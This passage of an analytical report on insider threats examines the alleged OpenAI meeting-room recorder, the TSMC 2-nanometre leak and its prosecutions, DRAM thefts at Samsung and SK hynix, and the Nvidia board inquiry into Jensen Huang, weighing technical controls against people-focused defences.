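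Faster tracing would still be very useful. Google's investigator closed the first inquiry into Ding without searching Ding's older logs. If a model can read a year of one person's logs in a few minutes, a security team has less excuse for skipping that step. The same tool would make it just as easy to search the records of employees whom nobody suspects.

OpenAI added that it had no indications at that point that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nothing prosecutors have charged contradicts this. But executives' conversations fall outside those categories, and an hour of them could be useful to a competitor that never saw any code. According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered research, product plans, technical progress, dealings with government and commercial relationships. Executives also used the room to brief government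 officials and business partners.

### Why controls on files and networks don't cover speech

Data loss prevention software inspects files, and two executives discussing a release date aloud don't create one. Encryption doesn't help either, because the people in the meeting have to hear one another. If somebody carries a recording out of the building, network monitors have no transfer to flag.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to meetings than to documents. A company can give one employee access to a budget, another to a research plan and a third to a contract, and keep each from seeing the rest. But a leadership meeting covers all three, along with doubts and disagreements that nobody writes down, and anyone who can hear it learns everything discussed.

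Companies therefore have to protect conversations mostly by securing the rooms where they happen. They can lock the door, record who goes in, check the room for devices, or ask people to leave their own devices outside. OpenAI had a rule about who could reserve the conference room, but a reservation rule may not keep people from walking in. Alfozan had no authority to enter, yet the FBI says he walked in on 5 October. By then OpenAI was filming the room and may have left it accessible on purpose, so the footage is poor evidence of how easy it was to get in before the filming began.

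Technical controls can protect some of the information surrounding a conversation. Calendars, room directories and travel plans are all stored on company systems, and anyone who reads them can learn where the important meetings will be. OpenAI's assistant made that information easier to find, since employees could ask a question in plain English instead of searching several systems. A company could have such an assistant reveal details of executives' meetings only to the people who arrange them. It could also treat a question about which executives will meet a foreign minister as more sensitive than one about how many chairs a room has. These measures would make it harder to plan where to listen in, but they would not stop someone who watches which rooms the executives use.

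When a company records its meetings or uses software to write the minutes, those conversations become files, with the same access limits and the same risk of theft as other files. Securing the meeting rooms gains the company very little if it then stores every transcript in a widely shared folder.

### Years of warnings from staff

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some staff had raised security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. These staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

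Their complaints were mainly about how much an ordinary employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single large shared store. Anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now sift through it. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on the messaging service Slack. Staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily.

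Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The explanation is believable because every access limit slows down somebody with a good reason to open the file. A manager sees that delay the same week, whereas a theft may not come to light for years, if ever.

OpenAI disputes much of this picture. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself, including against insiders. She said its recent actions show that the security programme is working. OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents.

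Two people told Reuters that OpenAI has begun to change its approach. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, recently took charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of the two said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August. That was before anyone found the recorder, so the discovery can't have prompted the move, and Reuters does not establish that the staff warnings did.

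The warnings warrant some caution because Reuters' sources are anonymous, and employees who feel ignored by management have a motive to emphasise the worst. Most large companies probably have engineers who think security is too lax. The reported complaints also do not mention meeting rooms, so they were not predictions of this particular incident.

Even so, these employees told management something that monitoring individuals would not have revealed. They knew which stores were open to people who didn't need them because they used those stores every day. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends clear channels for reporting concerns. The concerns reported at OpenAI were about who could access the stores, though discussions of such channels often assume that a concern will be about a colleague. Reports about access don't require anyone to judge a co-worker's character or go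 through personnel files, and the company can check them by looking at who has access to what.

They also depend on staff believing that somebody will act. An engineer who raises the same problem three times and sees nothing change will probably stop raising it or take it to a reporter, as some of these employees apparently did. Whistleblower law protects some disclosures outside the company, but once an employee makes one, the company can no longer fix the problem quietly.

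### Attentive people or missing locks

On one reading, the recorder is a case where people caught what network controls could not. Staff found the device, and security staff found a second one when they opened an unattended bag. File monitoring would not have detected either, however much OpenAI spent on it.

This is true, but it supports human-focused defences less than it seems to, because those defences rely on knowledge about people and OpenAI's staff noticed an object. The investigation began with the recorder and led to the employee, and no public evidence suggests that anyone had worried about Alfozan beforehand.

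Vetting probably would not have stopped him either, because a recruiter would have seen a strong candidate. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, noted from his LinkedIn profile that he had been a permanent resident since 2020, had studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked in the Bay Area's technology industry for about a decade, including at Meta.

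Later signals were more distinctive but mostly private. According to a court filing, a Saudi royal tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, in messages an employer would not normally see. His one-way ticket looks suspicious alongside a hidden recorder, but on its own it fits a new father going home on leave. A company that investigated every such trip would mostly investigate immigrants who had done nothing wrong. Tse had seen far more of Alfozan's communications than OpenAI could have, and he still found no spy story in the government's case.

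Alfozan's outside role is the only personal fact about him that a modest check might have found. CNBC described him as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, which lists a Saudi prince as another partner, according to Bot Mutiny. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew about the role or had approved it. Asking staff each year about outside business interests, and occasionally checking their answers, would have been as sensible at OpenAI as at Google. His answer might have led to a conversation about conflicts of interest, but it was unlikely to lead to a search of the meeting rooms.

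The other reading, that ordinary physical security was missing, fits the evidence better. A room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings had no camera. Once OpenAI installed one, it filmed Alfozan within days of the discovery. A locked door, or a record of who had opened it, might have stopped the alleged planting or identified the person responsible straight away. These measures count as technical controls, because a door reader checks only whether a badge has permission to open that door. The recorder is therefore mostly evidence for better technical controls in a room that the company had apparently not thought of as holding data.

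Locks and cameras do not stop an executive or assistant who is entitled to be in a meeting from recording it on a phone, and somebody has to review the camera footage. These limits could matter at the trial because prosecutors say they found recordings on Alfozan's computer. If he made them in meetings he was invited to, no lock would have kept him out, and OpenAI would have had to rely on a rule about personal devices or on a colleague noticing.

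## The leak of TSMC's 2-nanometre process and thefts at memory makers

For about two years Chen Li-ming, a former engineer at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), collected photographs of its confidential files to help his new employer, Tokyo Electron, sell TSMC more machines. TSMC is the world's largest contract chip maker, and its customers include Nvidia and Apple. Most of the photographs concerned its 2-nanometre process. The name refers to a generation of manufacturing technology rather than the size of anything on the chip. The case became public in August 2025, and Taiwan's Supreme Court made his ten-year sentence final in July 2026. TSMC says its own monitoring alerted it to the leak, whereas Google had needed an outside tip to uncover Ding's main uploads.

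### Why know-how can be worth more than a file

The settings in a process recipe can look unremarkable. In a 2024 theft case, TSMC asked Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) to protect the materials and thicknesses of protective layers, the contents of cleaning solutions and quality figures for each factory.

Engineers find such numbers by trial and error. They change a temperature or a gas mixture, run wafers, count the defects and start again. A change that helps one step can ruin a later one. The recipe records the setting that worked, but usually not the ones that failed or why, which the engineers remember. A rival with slightly different machines has to adjust the recipe, and someone who tuned the original will know which way to adjust it, so that person may be worth more to the rival than any one file.

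The know-how also stays valuable for years. In a 2026 case about a 0.13-micron process, which dates from the early 2000s, TSMC told Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court that a competitor with the data could copy TSMC's successes and shorten its own learning curve, and that the harm would be hard to estimate in money. TSMC was asking the court to restrict access to the evidence, so it had a reason to stress the data's value.

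### Photographs of colleagues' screens

Chen Li-ming worked on yield at TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron makes etching machines, which remove material from a wafer to leave the pattern of a circuit. Chip makers test whether these machines meet their requirements before using them in mass production. Prosecutors said Chen Li-ming wanted TSMC's data so that his employer could improve its machines and pass that test for the 2-nanometre process.

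Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, described the method from the court's summary of facts. In August 2023 he met Wu Ping-chun, a former colleague, in a visitor meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file on his work laptop and let him photograph it with his phone. In May 2025 he did much the same at the home of another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, who opened the file over a remote connection.

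A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, took the photographs himself. He was not authorised to use the database, so from May 2024 to June 2025 he logged in with the password of a colleague who knew nothing of the scheme, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). The court's reasons, as Domino Theory quotes them, refer to data on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre. Several news reports instead call the data 14-nanometre technology, which would make it about a decade old. They probably confused the process with the legal category, which covers manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below.

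### Charges, sentences and the supplier's fine

TSMC reported the leak to prosecutors on 8 July 2025. On 27 August, prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko under the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act (Taipei Times, 2025). Taiwan had amended the National Security Act in 2022 to protect a government list of "national core key technologies". Penalties reach 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$100 million, according to TVBS News' *TSMC engineers accused of stealing 2-nanometer chip secrets* (2025).

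*台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), a legal analysis by a former official of Taiwan's intellectual property office, sorts the offences by severity. The mildest is ordinary theft of a trade secret, which prosecutors can pursue only if the owner complains. Theft for use abroad carries a heavier penalty, and a heavier one still if the secret concerns a core technology. The most serious offence is stealing core technology for a foreign state or an organisation it controls. Prosecutors were able to accuse the three men of taking core technology for use abroad because Tokyo Electron's parent company is Japanese. They dropped the case against another TSMC employee, surnamed Liao, because they found no intent to use the secrets abroad and TSMC did not complain about him. 章 suspects that Liao had cooperated.

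In December 2025 prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron Taiwan with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. The Standard's *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electrons Taiwan unit in TSMC trade secrets case* called this the first corporate indictment under the Act over core technology secrets. In January 2026 prosecutors added charges over Chen Wei-chieh's photographs, which they had found in the supplier's cloud storage. The court gave its verdicts on 27 April.

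| Defendant | Part in the leak | How it came to light | Sought by prosecutors | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Asked former colleagues for files and photographed them | TSMC's internal investigation | 14 years, and 7 more in the second case | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Photographed files using a colleague's login | Files in the supplier's cloud storage, and Chen Li-ming's confession | 8 years 8 months | 6 years |
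| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files at TSMC's headquarters | TSMC's internal investigation | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened files at home | TSMC's internal investigation | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Deleted files after learning that TSMC had found out | Prosecutors' second investigation | 1 year | 10 months, suspended, and a fine of NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | Prosecutors' investigation of the company | NT$145 million in two cases | NT$150 million, suspended on conditions |

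On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, while Lu's appeal was pending, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Tokyo Electron Taiwan had to pay TSMC NT$100 million (about $3 million) and the treasury NT$50 million to have its fine suspended.

The money is minor for a company of Tokyo Electron's size. The damage to its standing with a major customer was probably worse, and its shares were down more than 4% within days of the news (Fortune, 2025). The company fired Chen Li-ming. It has stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry found that it had taken part as an organisation, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*, an Associated Press report.

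### How TSMC noticed

TSMC said it detected unauthorised activity during routine monitoring and credited its "comprehensive and robust monitoring mechanisms", according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach initiates legal action*. Prosecutors similarly said the company had noticed unusual access to "internal personnel files", according to Free Malaysia Today's *3 nabbed after TSMC reports ‘trade secret leaks’* (2025). "Personnel files" is probably a mistranslation, since the stolen data concerned manufacturing.

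The company has never disclosed exactly what its system picked up. Press accounts gathered by 章 describe a system that records who opens which file, when, from where, on what device and for how long. It reportedly alerts the security team when, for example, someone who is inside the building logs in from outside, or when someone turns pages at a regular pace. Someone photographing a technical document moves through it at about the same speed throughout, while a reader skips, stops and goes back. Photographing a screen sends nothing out of the network for data loss prevention software to detect, but the page requests are still logged.

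Other details from the press are less certain. According to one account, Chen Li-ming, while still at TSMC, kept each session to about three minutes to stay below an alarm threshold and took more than 400 photographs. According to another, he photographed a colleague's screen at a Starbucks in Hsinchu, and camera footage there confirmed it. Domino Theory's account of the court's findings mentions a meeting room and a home, but no café.

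On this evidence, technical monitoring detected the leak first. That counts against the strong form of the case for human-focused defences, which holds that device data can't expose an insider without knowledge of the person. Monitoring software can detect pages being turned at a regular pace without any information about Wu's pay, reviews or state of mind, and no published account credits a worried colleague, a personnel record or a tip.

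Personnel data would also have given TSMC little warning. The judge found that Chen Li-ming's main motive was to improve his performance at work, but by then he worked for another company, so TSMC had no current reviews of him. TSMC might have known that he was still friendly with former colleagues, but that would not have distinguished him from most engineers who change jobs.

TSMC's description of its own monitoring still calls for some caution. Taiwanese law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the company had a legal reason to praise its controls. A March 2026 detention ruling partly supports the description. In it, the 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026) listed TSMC's account records and monitoring-system records among the evidence against Chen Wei-chieh. These records helped to prove what he did, but they do not show what first aroused suspicion.

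### What the monitoring missed

The first photographs date from August 2023, almost two years before TSMC went to prosecutors in July 2025. Detecting a theft that late can lead to convictions and stop further losses, but it can't recover the information Chen Li-ming had already photographed.

Chen Wei-chieh's case exposed a different weakness. TSMC had applied least privilege by giving him no right to open the database, but he logged in with a borrowed password, so the system identified him as a colleague who had that right. The obvious remedy, also a technical one, is to require a fingerprint or a physical key as well as a password, so that a colleague can't lend access without noticing.

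Investigators and a suspect's confession did more to expose this part of the scheme. Prosecutors were investigating the supplier's responsibility for the first leak when they found more TSMC files in its cloud storage. *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (Hsieh and Wu, 2026) reported that Chen Li-ming confessed when prosecutors presented the evidence, and named his accomplice. Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and had his work laptop scrapped after he heard of the investigation, according to the court's detention ruling. Ko received the shortest prison term partly because he had helped to establish the facts. The detective work was good, but it came after a leak and was not a programme for noticing troubled employees beforehand.

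The investigation in a later TSMC case seems to have started outside the company. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for use in China. The case grew out of an inquiry into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military, according to James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*. The trade paper DIGITIMES reported that four former TSMC employees were among the accused (Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). If the allegations are true, counter-intelligence officers watching a network of people found something that TSMC's monitoring had missed or been unable to interpret.

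### Recruitment by competitors of memory makers

Chen Li-ming worked for a supplier that wanted TSMC's business, whereas memory makers typically fear that a competitor will hire the people who developed a process. Memory matters to AI because the chips that train large models sit beside stacks of DRAM, the fast working memory that feeds them data. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's DRAM.

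In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing the company's 18-nanometre DRAM process to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker that had hired him. In December 2025 Seoul prosecutors charged ten more people, including a former Samsung executive, over a newer generation of DRAM. The prosecutors alleged that a Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand before moving to CXMT, and that CXMT had obtained SK hynix technology through one of that company's suppliers.

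SK hynix also lost data when a Chinese employee printed thousands of pages about reducing defects shortly before she left for Huawei in 2022. A court sentenced her to 18 months in prison, and an appeal court raised the term to five years.

Smaller memory makers face the same problem. A former engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese company, received a sentence of one year and ten months for copying its 20-nanometre technology without permission, according to TIPLO (2024), a law firm's newsletter.

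Copying by hand into a notebook is the hardest of these methods for a technical control to catch. A printer can log its jobs and block one of several hundred pages, but copying a recipe from the screen by hand looks the same in the logs as reading it slowly. Knowing that the engineer had an offer from CXMT would have given Samsung a reason to look more closely, so the South Korean allegations support human-focused defences better than the TSMC case does. But an engineer with such an offer has a strong reason to hide it, as Ding hid his.

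### How prosecutors estimate losses

Seoul prosecutors estimated that the newer DRAM leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won (roughly $3.4 billion) in sales in 2024 alone, and that the eventual damage would reach tens of trillions of won. They also said Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the technology. These figures measure different things, and the gap between them suggests how uncertain such estimates are.

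The development cost is the easiest figure to establish because it appears in the victim's accounts. It overstates the thief's gain if the stolen part was small or out of date, and understates the victim's loss if the thief becomes a serious competitor. An estimate of lost sales includes the effect of that competition, but it requires an assumption about how much memory CXMT would have sold without the leak. CXMT also had state funding, its own researchers and machines from the same suppliers as everyone else, while Samsung was also losing ground to SK hynix in the most profitable memory for AI. Lost sales are also larger than lost profits because they include the cost of making the chips.

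A third method estimates what a willing buyer would have paid for a licence. Companies rarely license their newest process to a direct competitor, so there may be no real price to compare with the estimate.

The victim usually supplies most of the data for these methods, and a large figure helps prosecutors argue for a long sentence. The figure may still be right, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on security. The NT$100 million that Tokyo Electron Taiwan had to pay TSMC is also a poor guide, because it was a condition for suspending a fine. TSMC's loss could be far larger or close to nothing. Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

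### How a chip factory differs from a software lab

Unlike a software lab, a chip factory can't limit most sensitive work to its own staff, because it runs on other companies' machines. Suppliers' engineers need some process data to install and repair those machines and to adjust them for each new process. TSMC gave Tokyo Electron an award in 2024 for "technology collaboration and production support", as the Taipei Times noted. Suppliers visit all the time, so Chen Li-ming's meeting at headquarters would have looked like ordinary business, but it was a crime to show the material that Wu put on the screen.

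This makes former colleagues an unusually good channel. Engineers move between chip makers and suppliers throughout their careers, and a supplier values a recruit partly for the people they know at the customer. A TSMC engineer who helps an old friend improve a machine may even feel that TSMC will benefit, because it will use the machine. Training that warns staff about strangers and foreign agents will not prepare them for a request from a friend. A rule that states what they may show a supplier and who must approve it, with no exception for friends, would be more useful.

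Chip makers commonly ban personal phones from production areas, or require staff and visitors to cover or disable the cameras. Some also restrict memory sticks and laptops and search bags at the exit. These rules are technical controls, because they apply to an object regardless of who carries it, and they work best inside a closed building. Chen Li-ming used a visitors' meeting room and a private home. TSMC has strict rules for remote connections, but phone bans do not extend to engineers' homes. A company can keep its most sensitive files off remote connections, but it must then call engineers in when a machine fails at night. It can also mark each screen with the user's name, so that a photograph shows who opened the file.

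### Non-compete agreements and what people remember

A non-compete agreement bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Taiwan allows one for up to two years, and only if the employee had access to trade secrets and the employer pays reasonable compensation, at least half the employee's monthly wage. 章 describes a TSMC purchasing manager who accepted 18 months of such payments but joined the group that owns Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory maker, within five months of leaving TSMC in 2016. A court upheld the manager's agreement.

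An agreement of this kind would probably not have covered Chen Li-ming, because the rules limit it to employers that compete with the old one, and Tokyo Electron sells machines to TSMC. Taiwan also requires some people who have worked on government-funded core technology to get permission before they go to China, but that wouldn't have stopped him either, because he never had to leave Taiwan.

Senior staff pose the hardest problem because they remember the most. A research director left TSMC in 2009, waited out his two-year non-compete and joined Samsung. TSMC persuaded a court to bar him from Samsung until the end of 2015 by arguing that he could not do the new job without disclosing what he knew. 章 calls it the only such ruling in Taiwan so far. The doctrine protects the employer well, but it punishes people for what they might reveal. If courts applied it widely, experienced engineers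 could hardly change jobs.

TSMC is suing Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice-president who retired in July 2025 and joined Intel that October. TSMC says he told its general counsel that he was going to an academic institution. It also says that after he moved to an advisory unit in 2024, he kept asking research teams he no longer supervised to brief him on future processes. Prosecutors were investigating him in April 2026. 章 observes that staff could hardly refuse someone so senior, and that companies find their rules hardest to enforce on the people who could do the most harm. Least privilege would have to limit what a vice-president can ask staff to tell him, as well as which systems he can log in to.

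### What companies and governments changed

Tokyo Electron replaced the chairman, president and vice-president of its Taiwanese subsidiary in December 2025, which 章 interprets as a gesture to TSMC. After the verdict, Tokyo Electron promised to strengthen its information management. TSMC pledged tighter internal controls but gave no details. Withholding them is sensible for security, but it means outsiders can't judge whether TSMC has dealt with shared passwords or remote access.

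In July 2025, after a series of leaks, South Korea raised the maximum fine for sending a national core technology abroad from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion, and the maximum damages from three times the loss to five. Prosecutors also no longer have to prove that the accused meant the technology for use abroad, only that they knew it would be used there. Heavier penalties may deter an engineer who expects to be caught, but they will do less to deter one who has copied a recipe into a notebook and doubts that anyone will find out.

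Taiwan changed its law in 2022, and the TSMC case showed how prosecutors would use it against a supplier. A company whose employee steals secrets in the course of work escapes punishment only if it did its utmost to prevent the crime. Prosecutors said that Tokyo Electron Taiwan had general rules and warnings but no evidence of specific preventive measures. Industry groups have complained that the standard is vague and too broad, but it gives suppliers a reason to check what new recruits bring with them and to search their own storage for a customer's files. Tokyo Electron Taiwan was better placed than TSMC to find the photographs stored in its cloud.

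## The inquiry into Nvidia's chief executive

On 8 November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The reports concerned his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia's hardware. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. No one has established that she did, or that she obtained any secrets from him.

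The matter raises the problem that a chief executive who is under someone's influence, or who simply misjudges a customer, can do serious harm by approving a sale. The thefts at Google and TSMC did not raise this problem, because Ding and Chen Li-ming needed copies of files.

### What officials suspect, and the answers

US officials told the New York Times that the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang and that she had been sharing information with Beijing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting. The summary also includes Newsweek's caution that neither her alleged spying nor any gain to Beijing has been proven. China called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing". The intelligence behind the suspicion is secret, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

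Jensen Huang wrote in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her" and did not believe at the time that she was a spy (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). When the board opened its investigation, before it had made any findings, it said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Even a truthful denial can cover only what the speaker recognised as sensitive, and a skilled questioner tries to learn things that the other person doesn't think of as secret.

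The government's position is unclear. In November President Trump said the FBI was investigating the affair, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump says the FBI is investigating Jensen Huang’s affair*. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Both statements could be true, because investigators can look into a suspected intelligence operation without suspecting its target of a crime.

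According to *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, and US authorities separately suspected the company itself of helping Chinese customers get around export restrictions. Commerce Department officials who inspected a Malaysian site in 2024 reportedly found hardware still in its boxes, which could mean that the chips were on their way to China or that a data centre was behind schedule. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes further questions about whether the company is a front for the Chinese government. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it is cooperating with US inspections and has hired a US law firm to review its chip inventory. Singapore is also investigating.

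Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that Nvidia was still looking into companies linked to it. Tom's Hardware also cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia intervened in the US investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia says it has complied with export law.

In the CSET post *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, researchers at a Georgetown University centre, warn against treating these allegations as one. They argue that intelligence gathering, export evasion, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct can overlap but need different evidence and remedies. For example, a customer can smuggle chips without any spy being involved, and a spy who gets close to an executive may learn nothing useful.

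### Resignation, return and testimony

According to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to run the investigation. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November amid concern about national security. The finance chief, Colette Kress, ran the company until 23 November, when the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back.

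Nvidia said that the board was satisfied with Huang's candour and that, after hearing from senior US government officials, it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Huang testified that Trump called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2026) says that the board restored him at Trump's behest. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that the board now faces questions about its governance and independence.

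The board reinstated Huang before it had the findings of the investigation, which is still under way. The investigators report to a committee of independent directors, which gives them some protection. But the employees they need to interview about Huang now work for him again.

Two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs one of the committees, accused him of "willful blindness" about national security (de Guzman, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing*). At the public Senate hearing two days later, Huang said the relationship had lasted from late 2024 to late 2025 or early 2026, and that he never had any indication of a link to Chinese intelligence (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

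He also said that he had not told the board about it and that the directors had not asked him directly until recently. Senator Pete Ricketts said he did not believe Huang and called for subpoenas of board members. Huang's statement that he had not told the board is the most useful part of the testimony for the security question, because it matters whether or not Alice Huang was a spy. The directors did not know that their chief executive was close to a former senior figure at a customer, so they could not ask whether someone else should handle that customer.

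### Harm that breaks no technical rule

Access limits bar some people from certain actions, but a chief executive is allowed to take most of them. He can approve a customer the compliance team has doubts about, grant an exception to a sales rule, or arrange a meeting between a visitor and the head of chip design. If he does any of this for a bad reason, the company's systems will record a valid decision by an authorised person. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that Huang made such a decision for Megaspeed.

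Influence is harder to detect than theft. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego told Huang that spies influence their targets as well as gather information, according to the edited transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Huang has argued openly that US companies should be allowed to sell older chips to China. Many people hold that view for commercial reasons, and Nvidia stands to gain from such sales. An investigator trying to show that a friend had changed an executive's mind would need to know what the executive would have thought otherwise.

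The reporting line is another problem. Google's investigator could question Ding on a video call because Ding was one engineer among thousands, but a security officer who has doubts about the chief executive's friend has to raise them with somebody who can end the officer's career. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that such a warning may come too late, when the executive has grown attached to the person and no longer wants to hear it (Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). The same article reports that Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence work in 2026. They can't do much about a risk involving the chief executive if they can report it only through the chief executive.

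Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's chief security officer would now report directly to him. This helps with most threats, because a security chief who reports to the chief executive gets money and attention. But it makes the problem worse when the threat involves the chief executive, unless the security chief can also go to the independent directors without asking him. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee, which is the better model for dealing with that kind of threat.

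### Disclosure, the board and customer approval

Disclosure of conflicts of interest is the simplest defence. Executives tell the company about business interests and close relationships that could affect their decisions, usually once a year and again when something changes. The company then has someone else take those decisions, which is known as recusal. The relationship doesn't have to end, and nobody has to decide whether the other person is a spy. If Huang had disclosed his relationship, the board could have given another executive the final say on Megaspeed.

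The duty to disclose relies on the person with the most reason to keep quiet, and someone who is hiding a relationship from his family is unlikely to put it on a form. But the duty makes silence a breach, so the board can act on it without first proving espionage. If he does disclose, a blackmailer loses some leverage, because threatening to tell the company no longer works.

Executives' disclosures have to go to someone they don't control, such as the chair or a committee of independent directors. In November Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Committee made up entirely of independent directors, with its own lawyers and advisers. Such a committee can receive a disclosure, hear from a worried security officer and check that a recused executive is staying out of the matter, but it will learn little if management decides what it sees.

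Counterintelligence briefings cover how spies approach executives. O'Neill said an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. The warning signs he lists include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep secrets. Most of these signs also fit ambitious people who are good at networking, and executives meet many of them. A briefing is therefore more useful for teaching executives when to ask for a check than how to spot a spy. *The Executive Blind Spot in Corporate Counterintelligence* (Bosch, 2026) also covers travel rules and background checks on business partners, which don't depend on the executive becoming suspicious.

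Separate approval of sensitive customers is the most promising of these measures. A team that earns nothing from the sale decides whether the customer is acceptable, and the chief executive can overrule it only by giving the board a written reason. This is two-person control applied to a contract, so it counts as a technical control and doesn't require knowing about anyone's private life. It would limit the harm from an executive who is in love, in debt or just too optimistic about revenue.

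It is worth having even if there is never a spy. In February 2026 the Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines, for illegally shipping equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). Junior staff can cause trouble too. Taiwan is holding an Nvidia employee over alleged forgery and breach of trust, in a case about servers recorded as sold to South-East Asian companies but sent to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. Nvidia is not accused of wrongdoing in the case.

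Approving a sale can't show where the chips go afterwards. Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and said that the end users are often not his customers. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, though Huang said some customers and countries may refuse it. Checking a chip's location gives better evidence of diversion than anything a company could learn about the people who sold it.

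### What the government knew and whom it told

About a year before the story broke, intelligence officials briefed Trump on their findings, according to Newsroom America's summary of Newsweek's reporting. Jensen Huang says he never received a defensive briefing, a government warning that a foreign service might be targeting him through Alice Huang. If both accounts are right, the government had information about her that could have changed Nvidia's behaviour and did not share it with him.

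This supports human-focused defences in one respect, because the suspicion came from knowledge of people and could not have come from file logs. But that knowledge reportedly came from government surveillance, which a company has no power or right to conduct, and it would not have been in a personnel file.

Other companies have a similar complaint. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, Nextgov, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say the assistance is often one-sided. Agencies have reasons to hold back, because a warning can reveal a source, alert the suspect or ruin an innocent person. But a company that reports its worries and hears nothing back will probably report less next time.

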